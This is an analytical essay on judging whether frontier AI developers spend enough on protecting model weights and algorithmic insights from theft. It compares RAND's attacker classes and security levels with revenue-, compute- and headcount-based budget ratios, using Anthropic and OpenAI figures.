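# How to judge whether developers of strategic AI systems spend enough on security

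## What is being protected, from whom, and what "enough" can mean

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold files and know-how that foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal. All of them spend money on security, but there is no agreed way to determine how much they should spend. An ordinary firm can set its security budget as a percentage of revenue or of its IT budget. For an AI developer, that method may produce a figure far too low, because the likely attackers are stronger than an ordinary firm's and much of the damage from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

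### Weights and algorithmic insights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explained why a thief would target this file first. Producing the weights takes all the expensive inputs to AI development, which are data, research and computing time. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, and needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These prices are from 2024, but the argument depends only on the gap between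 the cost of building a model and the cost of running one.

Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that a thief can remove the safety measures by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. The thief does not get the developer's customers, staff or data centres, so the weights alone are worth more to a state that wants to use the model than to a rival that wants to sell it.

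The other asset is algorithmic insights, which are less tangible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier one, defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better architecture, a new way of cleaning training data, and a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Such improvements add up quickly. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

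Turning a stolen insight into a working model takes chips, data and capable engineers, so a criminal gang could do little with a training method except sell it. But an actor that has those resources can apply the insight to every later model, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single set of weights.

Insights are harder to contain than weights because they have no single location. Weights run to terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a small number of guarded servers and watch for large transfers. An insight may be in source code, a design document, a chat thread and the heads of forty people at once. Participants in the RAND workshop remarked that an idea as consequential as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call. They ranked human intelligence work (bribery,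 planted employees, careless talk at a conference) above every other threat to insights. Technical controls do little to prevent careless talk.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

How much protection is enough depends on who might attack. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can withstand operations of the matching class.

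| Class | Typical attackers | People | Duration | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts these |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts these |
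| OC4 | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely thwarts most |
| OC5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

Each budget covers one operation and excludes what the attacker already owns. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people working for a year is $100,000 per person, which pays for little beyond salaries. The state behind the operation supplies the tools, intercepted communications and legal protection. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of this class a year, so an AI developer could face one without being any state's top priority.

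RAND put a disgruntled researcher and a criminal syndicate in the same category, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The researcher has almost no budget but already has access.

The claims in the last column are weaker for the highest levels. An SL4 system "likely" stops most standard state operations, while an SL5 system is one that somebody could plausibly claim stops most OC5 operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out only in May 2026. Each level is also an informed opinion about what a set of measures would achieve. RAND built the levels from interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others thought no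 system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What outsiders know about current levels

People judging the security of leading AI companies have mostly claims and guesses to go on. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts these companies at broadly SL3 but offers no evidence. It identifies one SL4 measure at Anthropic, a control that lets only approved programs run. It also describes limits on outgoing data there, which fall short of SL4 because the network enforces them rather than the hardware. The essay lists lapses as well. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, and weeks earlier the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Neither incident was a theft of model weights, but both suggest weak spots in everyday controls.

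*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* is more sceptical. It guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible. xAI says its security would stop a motivated thief without state backing, which is close to claiming SL3, and the post calls this very implausible. The post and the essay may describe different times, so real improvements in security could explain some of the difference between them.

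Developers have a decent reason to say little about their security, since details could help attackers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, though its board and all full-time employees can read the whole text. The policy is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the level of security.

The broadest independent assessment is also cautious. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They also report no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though by 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time was permanently leaked.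 The absence of documented thefts is only weak evidence of security, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence suggests that leading developers are somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place. A claim that a developer could reliably stop an OC4 operation would need much more evidence than the companies have published.

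### What counts as security spending

Security spending has to be defined broadly here, as everything a developer gives up to make the theft of weights or insights less likely. Some of it is easy to find in the accounts, such as the security team's pay, software licences, guards, and outside firms hired to attempt a break-in. The rest is hard to count and grows with the security level.

Security spending on buildings is hard to separate from other construction costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures for protecting insights against OC4 attackers, including radio shielding, acoustically isolated rooms and perimeter intrusion detection. A company that puts these into a new office will probably record them as construction. The same goes for the purpose-built SL5 facilities in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which would run trained models with limited connectivity and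 fixed software. The security cost of such a facility is the amount by which its price exceeds that of an ordinary data centre with the same capacity, and this amount is not itemised on any invoice.

Staff time is another cost. Engineers draw research salaries while they sit through security reviews or wait for a second person to authorise access.

Slower research is probably the largest cost at the high security levels, and the least visible because it does not appear in the budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at the third of their five levels for insights and to reshape how an organisation works at the fourth and fifth. Those two levels include strict travel rules, separate compartments for research teams, an end to remote work on sensitive insights and possibly living quarters on site. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research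 and such rules slow the work by 5 per cent, it loses about $500 million a year. The workshop experts generally agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, but they differed over whether the need justified the expense in a given company.

Two developers can therefore report the same security budget while one gives up several times as much as the other. Any measure based on reported figures has this problem.

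### Three meanings of "adequate"

People who call a security budget adequate may mean it is in line with what comparable companies spend. They may mean it is economically efficient, which is to say that another dollar of spending would prevent less than a dollar of loss. Or they may mean it is sufficient, which is to say that a named class of attacker would probably fail.

Defining efficiency requires two more terms. Expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by the loss it would cause. External loss is the part of that loss that would fall on anyone other than the developer, such as victims of cyberattacks carried out with a stolen model, or a country whose technological lead shrinks.

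An invented case shows how the verdicts can differ. A developer spends $300 million a year on security, while its closest rivals average $200 million. It has a 5 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and the theft would cost the company $5 billion, so its expected loss is $250 million a year. Spending another $100 million would cut the chance to 4 per cent. Experts judge that the present defences would stop an OC3 operation but not an OC4 one.

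This developer's security budget looks generous compared with its peers' budgets. It is also efficient if only the developer's own losses count, because spending another $100 million would reduce its expected loss by only $50 million. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to outsiders, the same $100 million would reduce total expected loss by $250 million, so the budget is too small. The budget is insufficient against an OC4 attacker, whatever the losses are. This is consistent with a risk of only 5 per cent, because that figure allows for the chance that no such attacker tries this year, whereas a test of sufficiency assumes an attempt.

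Each meaning of "enough" has a weakness. Matching peers may not be enough, because they can all be doing too little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve developers and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The grades cover written policies, not security budgets, but they illustrate how even the best practices in an immature industry can fall far short of full marks. Whether spending is efficient depends on whose losses are counted. RAND considers it reasonable for organisations to set their own security requirements when they answer mainly for their own economic well-being, but a problem when a breach would have broad consequences for society. Sufficient security may be out of reach at any price a company can pay by itself. Bengio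 and colleagues note that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. Someone must also choose which attacker the security should be sufficient against. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, a higher level than either outside estimate gives the leading companies.

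Four yardsticks can turn these ideas into a figure. Two are ratios: security spending as a share of revenue, and as a share of spending on IT or compute, especially the chips that train and run the developer's models. The third, the value of the protected asset, ties spending to the expected loss it averts. The fourth, cost to compromise, ties spending to what an attacker would have to spend to succeed. The ratios are by far the easiest to calculate, since each needs only two totals from a company's books. Their targets normally come from other firms' behaviour, so in practice they test for parity with peers. Asset value is a test of efficiency, and cost to compromise comes closest to a test of sufficiency.

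## Security spending as a share of revenue

If a developer sets aside a fixed percentage of revenue for security, anyone who knows its revenue can calculate the budget. Until recently, outsiders knew the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic only from leaks and company statements. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before it first sells shares to the public. The filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that about $72.4 billion of the loss came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A developer could not sensibly set its security budget as a share of such a loss, which is one reason to use revenue instead of profit.

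A percentage also makes companies of different sizes comparable. A board can compare its company's figure with a bank's or a software firm's, and an insurer can ask every applicant for total security spending and total revenue. IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, reports in its *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) that heads of security often cite the ratio when they discuss budgets with the chief executive and the board. If a theft leads to a lawsuit, spending in line with similar companies is some evidence that the developer took due care, the care a reasonable company would take.

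A better argument for the ratio than convenience is that it can draw on the experience of many firms. No single firm suffers enough serious breaches to learn from its own experience how much security is worth paying for, but thousands of firms together do. If those that spend too little suffer for it, and those that spend too much notice the waste, the average should drift towards a sensible level. A company that adopts the average then benefits from what the others have learned.

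### What other firms spend

IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search have surveyed heads of security every year since 2020, and 587 responded in 2025. *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) is a narrower survey by RH-ISAC, a group through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats. It covers 201 heads of security, who answered in December 2025. All the ratios below are averages of self-reported figures.

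| Survey | Budget year | Security as share of revenue | Security as share of IT budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS, all sectors | 2020 | 0.50% | 8.6% |
| IANS, all sectors | 2022 | 0.48% | 9.9% |
| IANS, all sectors | 2024 | 0.69% | 11.9% |
| IANS, all sectors | 2025 | 0.69% | 10.9% |
| RH-ISAC, retail and hospitality | 2024 | 0.57% | 5.7% |
| RH-ISAC, retail and hospitality | 2025 | 0.75% | 5.8% |

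Security's share of IT spending fell in 2025, probably because companies were putting so much new money into AI and cloud computing. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) describes the same shift among 355 heads of security at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Jones's *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (2026) reports that security budgets grew by 5 per cent in the 2026 edition of the all-sector survey. Unless revenues changed at a very different rate, security spending is probably still close to 0.7 per cent of revenue.

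The 2025 sample consists mostly of ordinary companies. Of the respondents, 88 per cent are in the United States. Finance and technology account for 21 per cent each, and manufacturing and healthcare for 11 per cent each. Only 8 per cent work at companies with revenue above $20 billion.

Spending also varies widely around the averages. In the retail and hospitality survey, 53 per cent of respondents put their security spending at half a per cent of revenue or less, so a minority of heavy spenders must be raising the average to 0.75 per cent. Even that average is doubtful. The same respondents put IT spending at 3.9 per cent of revenue and security at 5.8 per cent of IT spending. Multiplying these gives 0.23 per cent of revenue for security, less than a third of what they reported directly. RH-ISAC acknowledges the mismatch, suggests that respondents estimated their answers and that averaging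 over brackets distorted the results, and warns readers not to treat the figures as exact.

Larger companies also appear to spend a smaller share of revenue on security. In the 2026 IANS survey, budgets ranged from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies above $10 billion. Those budgets are 1 per cent of $100 million and 0.3 per cent of $10 billion, though the comparison is rough because both revenue groups are open-ended. A figure of 0.7 per cent can serve as a placeholder for the norm, but the surveys would support anything from about 0.2 to 1 per cent.

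### Whether the norm carries over to an AI developer

Judging an AI developer's security spending by the share of revenue that other firms spend makes sense only if the developer's losses from a breach grow with its revenue, its attackers are mostly opportunists, and the other firms already spend about the right amount.

A retailer's losses from a security breach grow roughly with its revenue. If ransomware shuts its tills for a week, it loses a week's sales, and a chain with ten times the sales probably holds about ten times as many customer records. But if a thief copies an AI model's weights, the developer still has its own copy and can keep serving paying customers. The damage depends on what the model can do, how far ahead it is of models that anyone can download, and who now has it. Much of the damage is external loss, which never appears in the developer's accounts. Revenue is a partial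 guide to the damage, because more capable models tend to sell better. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and competitors' products, and it usually arrives months after the model has become worth stealing.

Spending parity is useful if attackers are opportunists who look for easy targets, because a company then needs only to be a little harder to attack than its peers. Retailers seem to worry mainly about this kind of threat. The problems that respondents could choose from in the RH-ISAC survey include phishing, ransomware, fraud and the theft of payment card data, but not espionage by states. An intelligence service that wants a leading AI model has perhaps half a dozen places to look for one, so weaker security at a retailer won't divert it.

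How a developer's security compares with that of other AI developers matters somewhat, since a state may target the weakest of them. But if RAND's estimate of how many OC4 operations a leading cyber power can mount in a year is right, such a state could attack all of them.

Whether other firms spend about the right amount is harder to judge. In the 2025 IANS survey, only 11 per cent of heads of security called their teams adequately staffed, and 53 per cent called them understaffed. This is weak evidence of underspending, because heads of security have an interest in saying they need more staff. The reasons budgets change are more informative. RH-ISAC let respondents name up to three reasons for an expected budget increase. Company growth was the most common, at 37 per cent, followed by the usual annual adjustment, at 34 per cent. Twenty per cent named increased risk, and 7 per cent named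 an incident or breach.

In the 2026 IANS survey, 48 per cent of respondents whose budgets grew cited increased business or operational risk, the most common reason, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*. Only 3 per cent named a major breach in their industry as the main reason. This is some evidence against the idea that firms learn from one another's breaches, though some respondents who cited risk may have had such breaches in mind. The survey also found that a company's ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth, which suggests that budgets depend on available money at least as much as on risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* reports that 71 per cent of companies backed by venture capital raised their security budgets, compared with 52 per cent of listed companies.

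The surveys also influence the budgets they measure. IANS advises heads of security to research what their peers spend and use the results in budget requests. If enough companies do this, the average can stay too high or too low for years without anyone noticing.

### One developer at $1 billion and at $81 billion

Anthropic's growth shows how quickly a security budget set as a share of revenue can change. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. One unnamed source told Reuters that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The latest figure, from a company filing, is $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The table applies the 0.7 per cent norm to these figures and to the revenue in the S-1. It shows what Anthropic would spend under the norm, and its actual security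 budget may be quite different.

| Revenue measure | Annual revenue | Security budget at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, start of 2025 | About $1 billion | $7 million |
| Actual revenue, July 2025 to June 2026 | At most $20.1 billion | At most $141 million |
| Second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $46.2 billion | $324 million |
| Run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Over $455 million |
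| Run rate, filing reported in November 2026 | $81 billion | $567 million |

The figure for actual revenue is an upper limit. The S-1 gives total revenue of $5.0 billion for 2023 to 2025 and $1.163 billion for the first half of 2025, so revenue in the second half of 2025 was at most about $3.8 billion. Adding the $16.3 billion from the first half of 2026 gives $20.1 billion.

In 2026, the same percentage can give a budget of $141 million or one four times as large, depending on which revenue figure the company uses. This weakens the claim that the ratio rests on a firm number. Reported revenue is firm but soon goes out of date in a company growing this fast. Using a run rate avoids that problem but assumes that a recent period will repeat all year. The first version of the S-1 left the run rate blank.

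The prescribed budget grows 81-fold between the first row and the last, in under two years. The need for security probably didn't grow as much, although the case that it did is stronger than it may seem. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Over 22 months, capabilities would grow roughly 7-fold at the slower rate and 45-fold at the faster one. If a thief's gain from stealing a model rises in proportion, the stakes may have grown nearly as fast as revenue.

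The cost of protecting a model doesn't have to rise in proportion to the stakes. Restricting access to the weights, vetting the people who have access and checking the hardware cost much the same however capable the model is. Some costs grow with the business, because a larger company has more staff and contractors to vet and more data centres holding copies of the weights. Customers add less, because they can use the model without ever receiving its weights. Kahawatungu reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, but that growth doesn't imply a twelvefold increase in the ways to steal the model.

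Suppose the cost of adequate protection has grown tenfold since the start of 2025. If $567 million is the right budget now, the right budget then was about $57 million, and the ratio would have provided only an eighth of it. If $7 million was the right budget then, $70 million is right now, and the ratio gives about eight times that. The same percentage can be right at both dates only if the cost of protection grew 81-fold, as revenue did.

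The early figure of $7 million is the clearer mistake. If a security engineer costs $350,000 a year, it pays for 20 engineers and leaves nothing for software, guards or outside testers. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers, and its weights would have interested the same intelligence services as today.

The recent figure could be too high. In the IANS survey, security budgets grow about 5.5 times for each tenfold rise in revenue. If that pattern holds for very large companies, one with revenue of $81 billion would spend about a quarter of $567 million. This is only a rough indication, because it extrapolates a long way from two rough data points. Fast growth also makes it hard to spend a fixed share of revenue well. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, and at 0.7 per cent its quarterly security budget would have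 risen from $33 million to $81 million. Few security teams could hire and train people that quickly, and a team that had to spend the money anyway would be likely to waste some of it.

A fall in revenue would cause the opposite problem. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its growth rate may not be sustainable. If a price war halved the company's revenue, spending a fixed share of revenue on security would halve the security budget too, even though the weights would be just as useful to a thief.

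### Models that earn nothing

Sales are least informative about the models that a company doesn't sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and potentially dangerous models probably operate inside the companies, where outsiders can barely examine them. Companies build some of these models to help with their own AI research and never intend to release them. Others are "helpful-only" versions, which staff use for safety tests and which lack the safeguards a thief would otherwise have to remove. Developers also train some versions on material such as biological data to find out how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands.

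Two developers might each build a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. One sells access to its model and earns $10 billion a year. The other judges its model too dangerous to release and uses it only for internal research. If security spending is set at 0.7 per cent of revenue, the first model adds $70 million a year to its developer's security budget and the second adds nothing. Yet a state may have more reason to steal the second, because it could perhaps pay for access to the first through a front company, while theft may be the only way to get the second.

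Companies apply the ratio to their total revenue, not model by model, so Anthropic could protect an unsold model out of a budget that its other models pay for. But that budget would not change on the day the new model was finished, even though the company would then have something much more worth stealing. A developer with no products, living on investors' money until it has built a very powerful system, has no revenue, so spending 0.7 per cent of revenue on security would mean spending nothing.

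An unsold model may be cheaper to guard because it can run on fewer machines, with fewer people allowed near it, and doesn't have to be available to customers around the clock. This could justify spending less on it than on a widely sold model of the same ability, but it wouldn't justify spending nothing. OpenAI has already accepted in principle that unreleased models need protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the company's Preparedness Framework requires additional security during development for models that have reached, or are expected to reach, its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not they are ever released. The essay also ties protection to what a model can do, proposing that developers defend any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one against at least OC4 attackers.

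Training and running an unsold model takes chips and electricity, so the model adds to the developer's computing costs even when it brings in no revenue.

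## Security spending as a share of IT, compute or staff

A developer that ties its security budget to its computing costs will have some money to protect a model even if the model earns nothing. The case for measuring an ordinary firm's security spending against its IT spending is that the IT budget pays for the laptops, servers, accounts and software that an attacker might break into. A retailer that installs 500 connected scanners in a warehouse has 500 more devices to patch and monitor, whether or not its sales rise.

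Most of an AI developer's IT spending goes on compute, and there are other reasons to measure security spending against it. Compute is the largest cost of making a model's weights, so the amount spent on it is a rough estimate of what a thief would save by stealing them. Compute spending also rises during training, months before the model brings in any revenue.

Headcount is another possible denominator. The share of employees who work on security can show effort that isn't visible in a budget, because a company can buy costly software without having anyone to configure it properly. Headcount also doesn't change with the price of chips.

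### What AI developers spend money on

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, which did not separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
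|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% of expenses | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |

Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) has since reported Anthropic's own figures for 2025, which show operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. Compute was therefore 58 per cent of spending, compared with the 70 per cent that Epoch's figures imply. Epoch's figure for compute was close, but its figure for everything else was too low, unless the two totals cover different items. With the newer figures, compute makes up roughly 60 per cent of spending at all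 three companies, although Anthropic is far larger than the other two.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on training runs that produce released models at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion in research compute on these runs in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

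The cost of the final training run is roughly what someone who already knew how to produce the weights would spend to produce them again. The developer learned how through experiments, so the cost of those experiments has more to do with algorithmic insights. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. A developer that wants to protect its insights as well as its weights should therefore use all of its research compute as the denominator.

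### OpenAI's budget for 2024 under each ratio

OpenAI's revenue and compute spending for 2024 are both roughly known, so the ratios can be compared directly. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) draws on audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified. Fortune (2026) reports 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion from those accounts. OpenAI's finance chief has used a figure of $6 billion for 2024, according to a Reuters report repeated by the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg. The higher figure is best read as a run rate, since revenue was growing fast.

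The $5 billion for research compute is less certain. Epoch AI derived it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so part of it is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. The total is at least consistent with the audited accounts. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that research and development expenses totaled $7.81 billion in 2024, which could include $5 billion of compute as well as salaries.

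The table uses round placeholders of 0.7 per cent for revenue and 10 per cent for compute. It shows what OpenAI would spend on security under each rule, not what it actually spent.

| Denominator | Total for 2024 | Percentage | Security budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue | $3.7 billion | 0.7% | $26 million |
| Revenue run rate | $6 billion | 0.7% | $42 million |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 10% | $50 million |
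| Research compute | $5 billion | 10% | $500 million |
| All compute, including serving users | $6.8 billion | 10% | $680 million |

The surveyed ratios for 2024 give similar results. At the IANS averages, OpenAI would spend $595 million on security if the budget were set as a share of research compute, or $26 million if it were set as a share of booked revenue. At the lower RH-ISAC averages, it would spend $285 million or $21 million.

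The rules give different budgets because they come from companies that spend little on IT. The two IANS averages give the same budget only if IT spending is about 5.8 per cent of revenue. Retail and hospitality companies spent 3.2 per cent in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. OpenAI's research compute alone came to 135 per cent of its booked revenue, 23 times the IANS proportion, so the compute rule gives a budget 23 times as large as the revenue rule does.

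The gap also changes quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's compute costs fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026. With the placeholder percentages, the compute rule would have given Anthropic a security budget 29 times as large as the revenue rule in the earlier period and 8 times as large in the later one. This change came from customers paying more for each dollar Anthropic spent on compute, which is not evidence of any change in who was trying to steal the weights.

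### Why an IT norm doesn't fit a compute bill

Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, but they create little security work relative to their price. Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt site puts the cost at about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase of servers and buildings spread over their working lives. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60 per cent of that total, and running the site costs only $0.9 billion a year. Under the ten per cent norm, the owner would spend $850 million a year on security, nearly as much as on all running costs, including electricity, staff and maintenance.

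The result also depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. Epoch's estimate of the annual cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A security budget of 10 per cent of annual cost could therefore be $1.3 billion or $700 million for the same building.

A developer's security costs probably depend much more on the number of sites, suppliers and people with access than on the number of chips. If a developer goes from 50,000 identical chips to 100,000 at the same site, the number of ways to attack the cluster doesn't double, because the new chips run the same software behind the same network boundary and have the same administrators. Fixing a flaw in that software protects all the chips at once. Some costs do rise, because there are more deliveries to inspect and more technicians with physical access, and a second site would need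 its own perimeter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI's security needs surely grew too, but it would be surprising if they grew that much.

Anthropic's compute spending has risen even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Ten per cent of compute spending would have been $43 million in 2023 and would be close to $4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. That would pay for more than 11,000 security engineers at $350,000 each. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company could probably spend that much on security only by building on the scale of purpose-built SL5 facilities.

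A developer could leave out the chips and apply the norm only to office networks, laptops and internal software, which is closer to what the surveyed companies mean by IT. If Anthropic spent $20,000 per employee on these (an invented figure), its ordinary IT budget would be $106 million, and 10 per cent of that would be about $11 million. But this calculation ignores the machines that hold the weights. The same norm can therefore give $11 million or $4 billion, depending on what counts as IT. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company's compute costs are spread across research, sales and marketing, and the cost of serving customers, so its accounts have no single IT line to take a percentage of.

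If a developer sets its security budget as a share of training costs, cheaper training lowers the budget without making theft less likely. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. If OpenAI had tied its security budget to the cost of the final run, it would probably have cut the budget for the newer model. Tying it to spending on all research compute would have avoided this, since Epoch projected that this spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

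Someone could defend the cut by arguing that cheaper training also reduces the gain from theft, since the thief could train a similar model for less. I expect this to hold for improvements that everyone knows about.

 If the saving comes from the developer's own secret methods, though, a thief without those methods would still have to pay the old price.

Compute can also become more expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at well above its usual prices. A rule that set security spending at 10 per cent of compute spending would have added $500 million to the security budget, some of it only because prices were higher. Ordinary firms saw a milder version of this in 2025, when security's share of IT spending fell even though security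 budgets grew by 4 per cent on average, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

### The part of the bill that cloud providers pay

OpenAI owned hardly any computing hardware in 2024 and trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax rents all of its research compute and Z.ai appears to rent most of it. Anthropic also depends heavily on outside suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

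When a developer rents a data centre, the owner pays for guards, fences, the vetting of technicians and much of the hardware security, and recovers the cost through the rent. The developer records the whole rent as compute, so part of the cost of protecting the weights is counted in the denominator of the ratio of security to compute spending when it belongs in the numerator.

Comparing security spending as a share of compute spending can easily mislead when one developer rents its data centres and another owns them, as Google does, because the renter counts its provider's security spending as rent. Suppose a developer pays $5 billion a year in rent, of which the provider spends $100 million on security, and spends another $200 million on security itself. It would report $200 million, or 4 per cent. If it owned the same data centres at the same annual cost and kept the same guards, it would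 report $300 million, or 6 per cent, but the model weights would be no safer. Correcting for this is difficult because the same guards protect many customers at once, and even Epoch's detailed cost model has no separate line for security.

Renting may also make good protection cheaper, since a large cloud company can spread the cost of an experienced security team over thousands of customers. But each new provider is another organisation that an attacker could get in through. Tom's Hardware lists SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda among Anthropic's suppliers, in addition to the three large cloud companies. If Anthropic put its weights in all of their data centres, the least secure one would matter most, however much the other providers spent.

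A developer can set security requirements for its providers. At least one version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how models would meet its criteria in a partner's data centre. The best time to negotiate such requirements is before signing a contract. Anthropic has few ways to end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless the provider commits a material breach and fails to fix it, and whether weak security would count as a material breach depends on the terms.

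### Counting people

Anthropic said in 2024 that around 8 per cent of its employees worked on "security-adjacent areas", and that it expected the share to grow. If the share were still 8 per cent, the company would now have about 420 such employees. At $350,000 each, they would cost roughly $150 million a year. That is about a quarter of 0.7 per cent of its latest run rate, and a small fraction of 10 per cent of its compute spending.

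The 8 per cent is hard to compare with other figures because "security-adjacent" could cover many kinds of job. A headcount also leaves out contractors and the cloud providers' guards, and the share falls whenever the company hires more salespeople. A bigger problem is that leading AI developers have few employees relative to the value of their assets. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million a year per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. A normal share of such a small workforce may be too few people to protect those assets.

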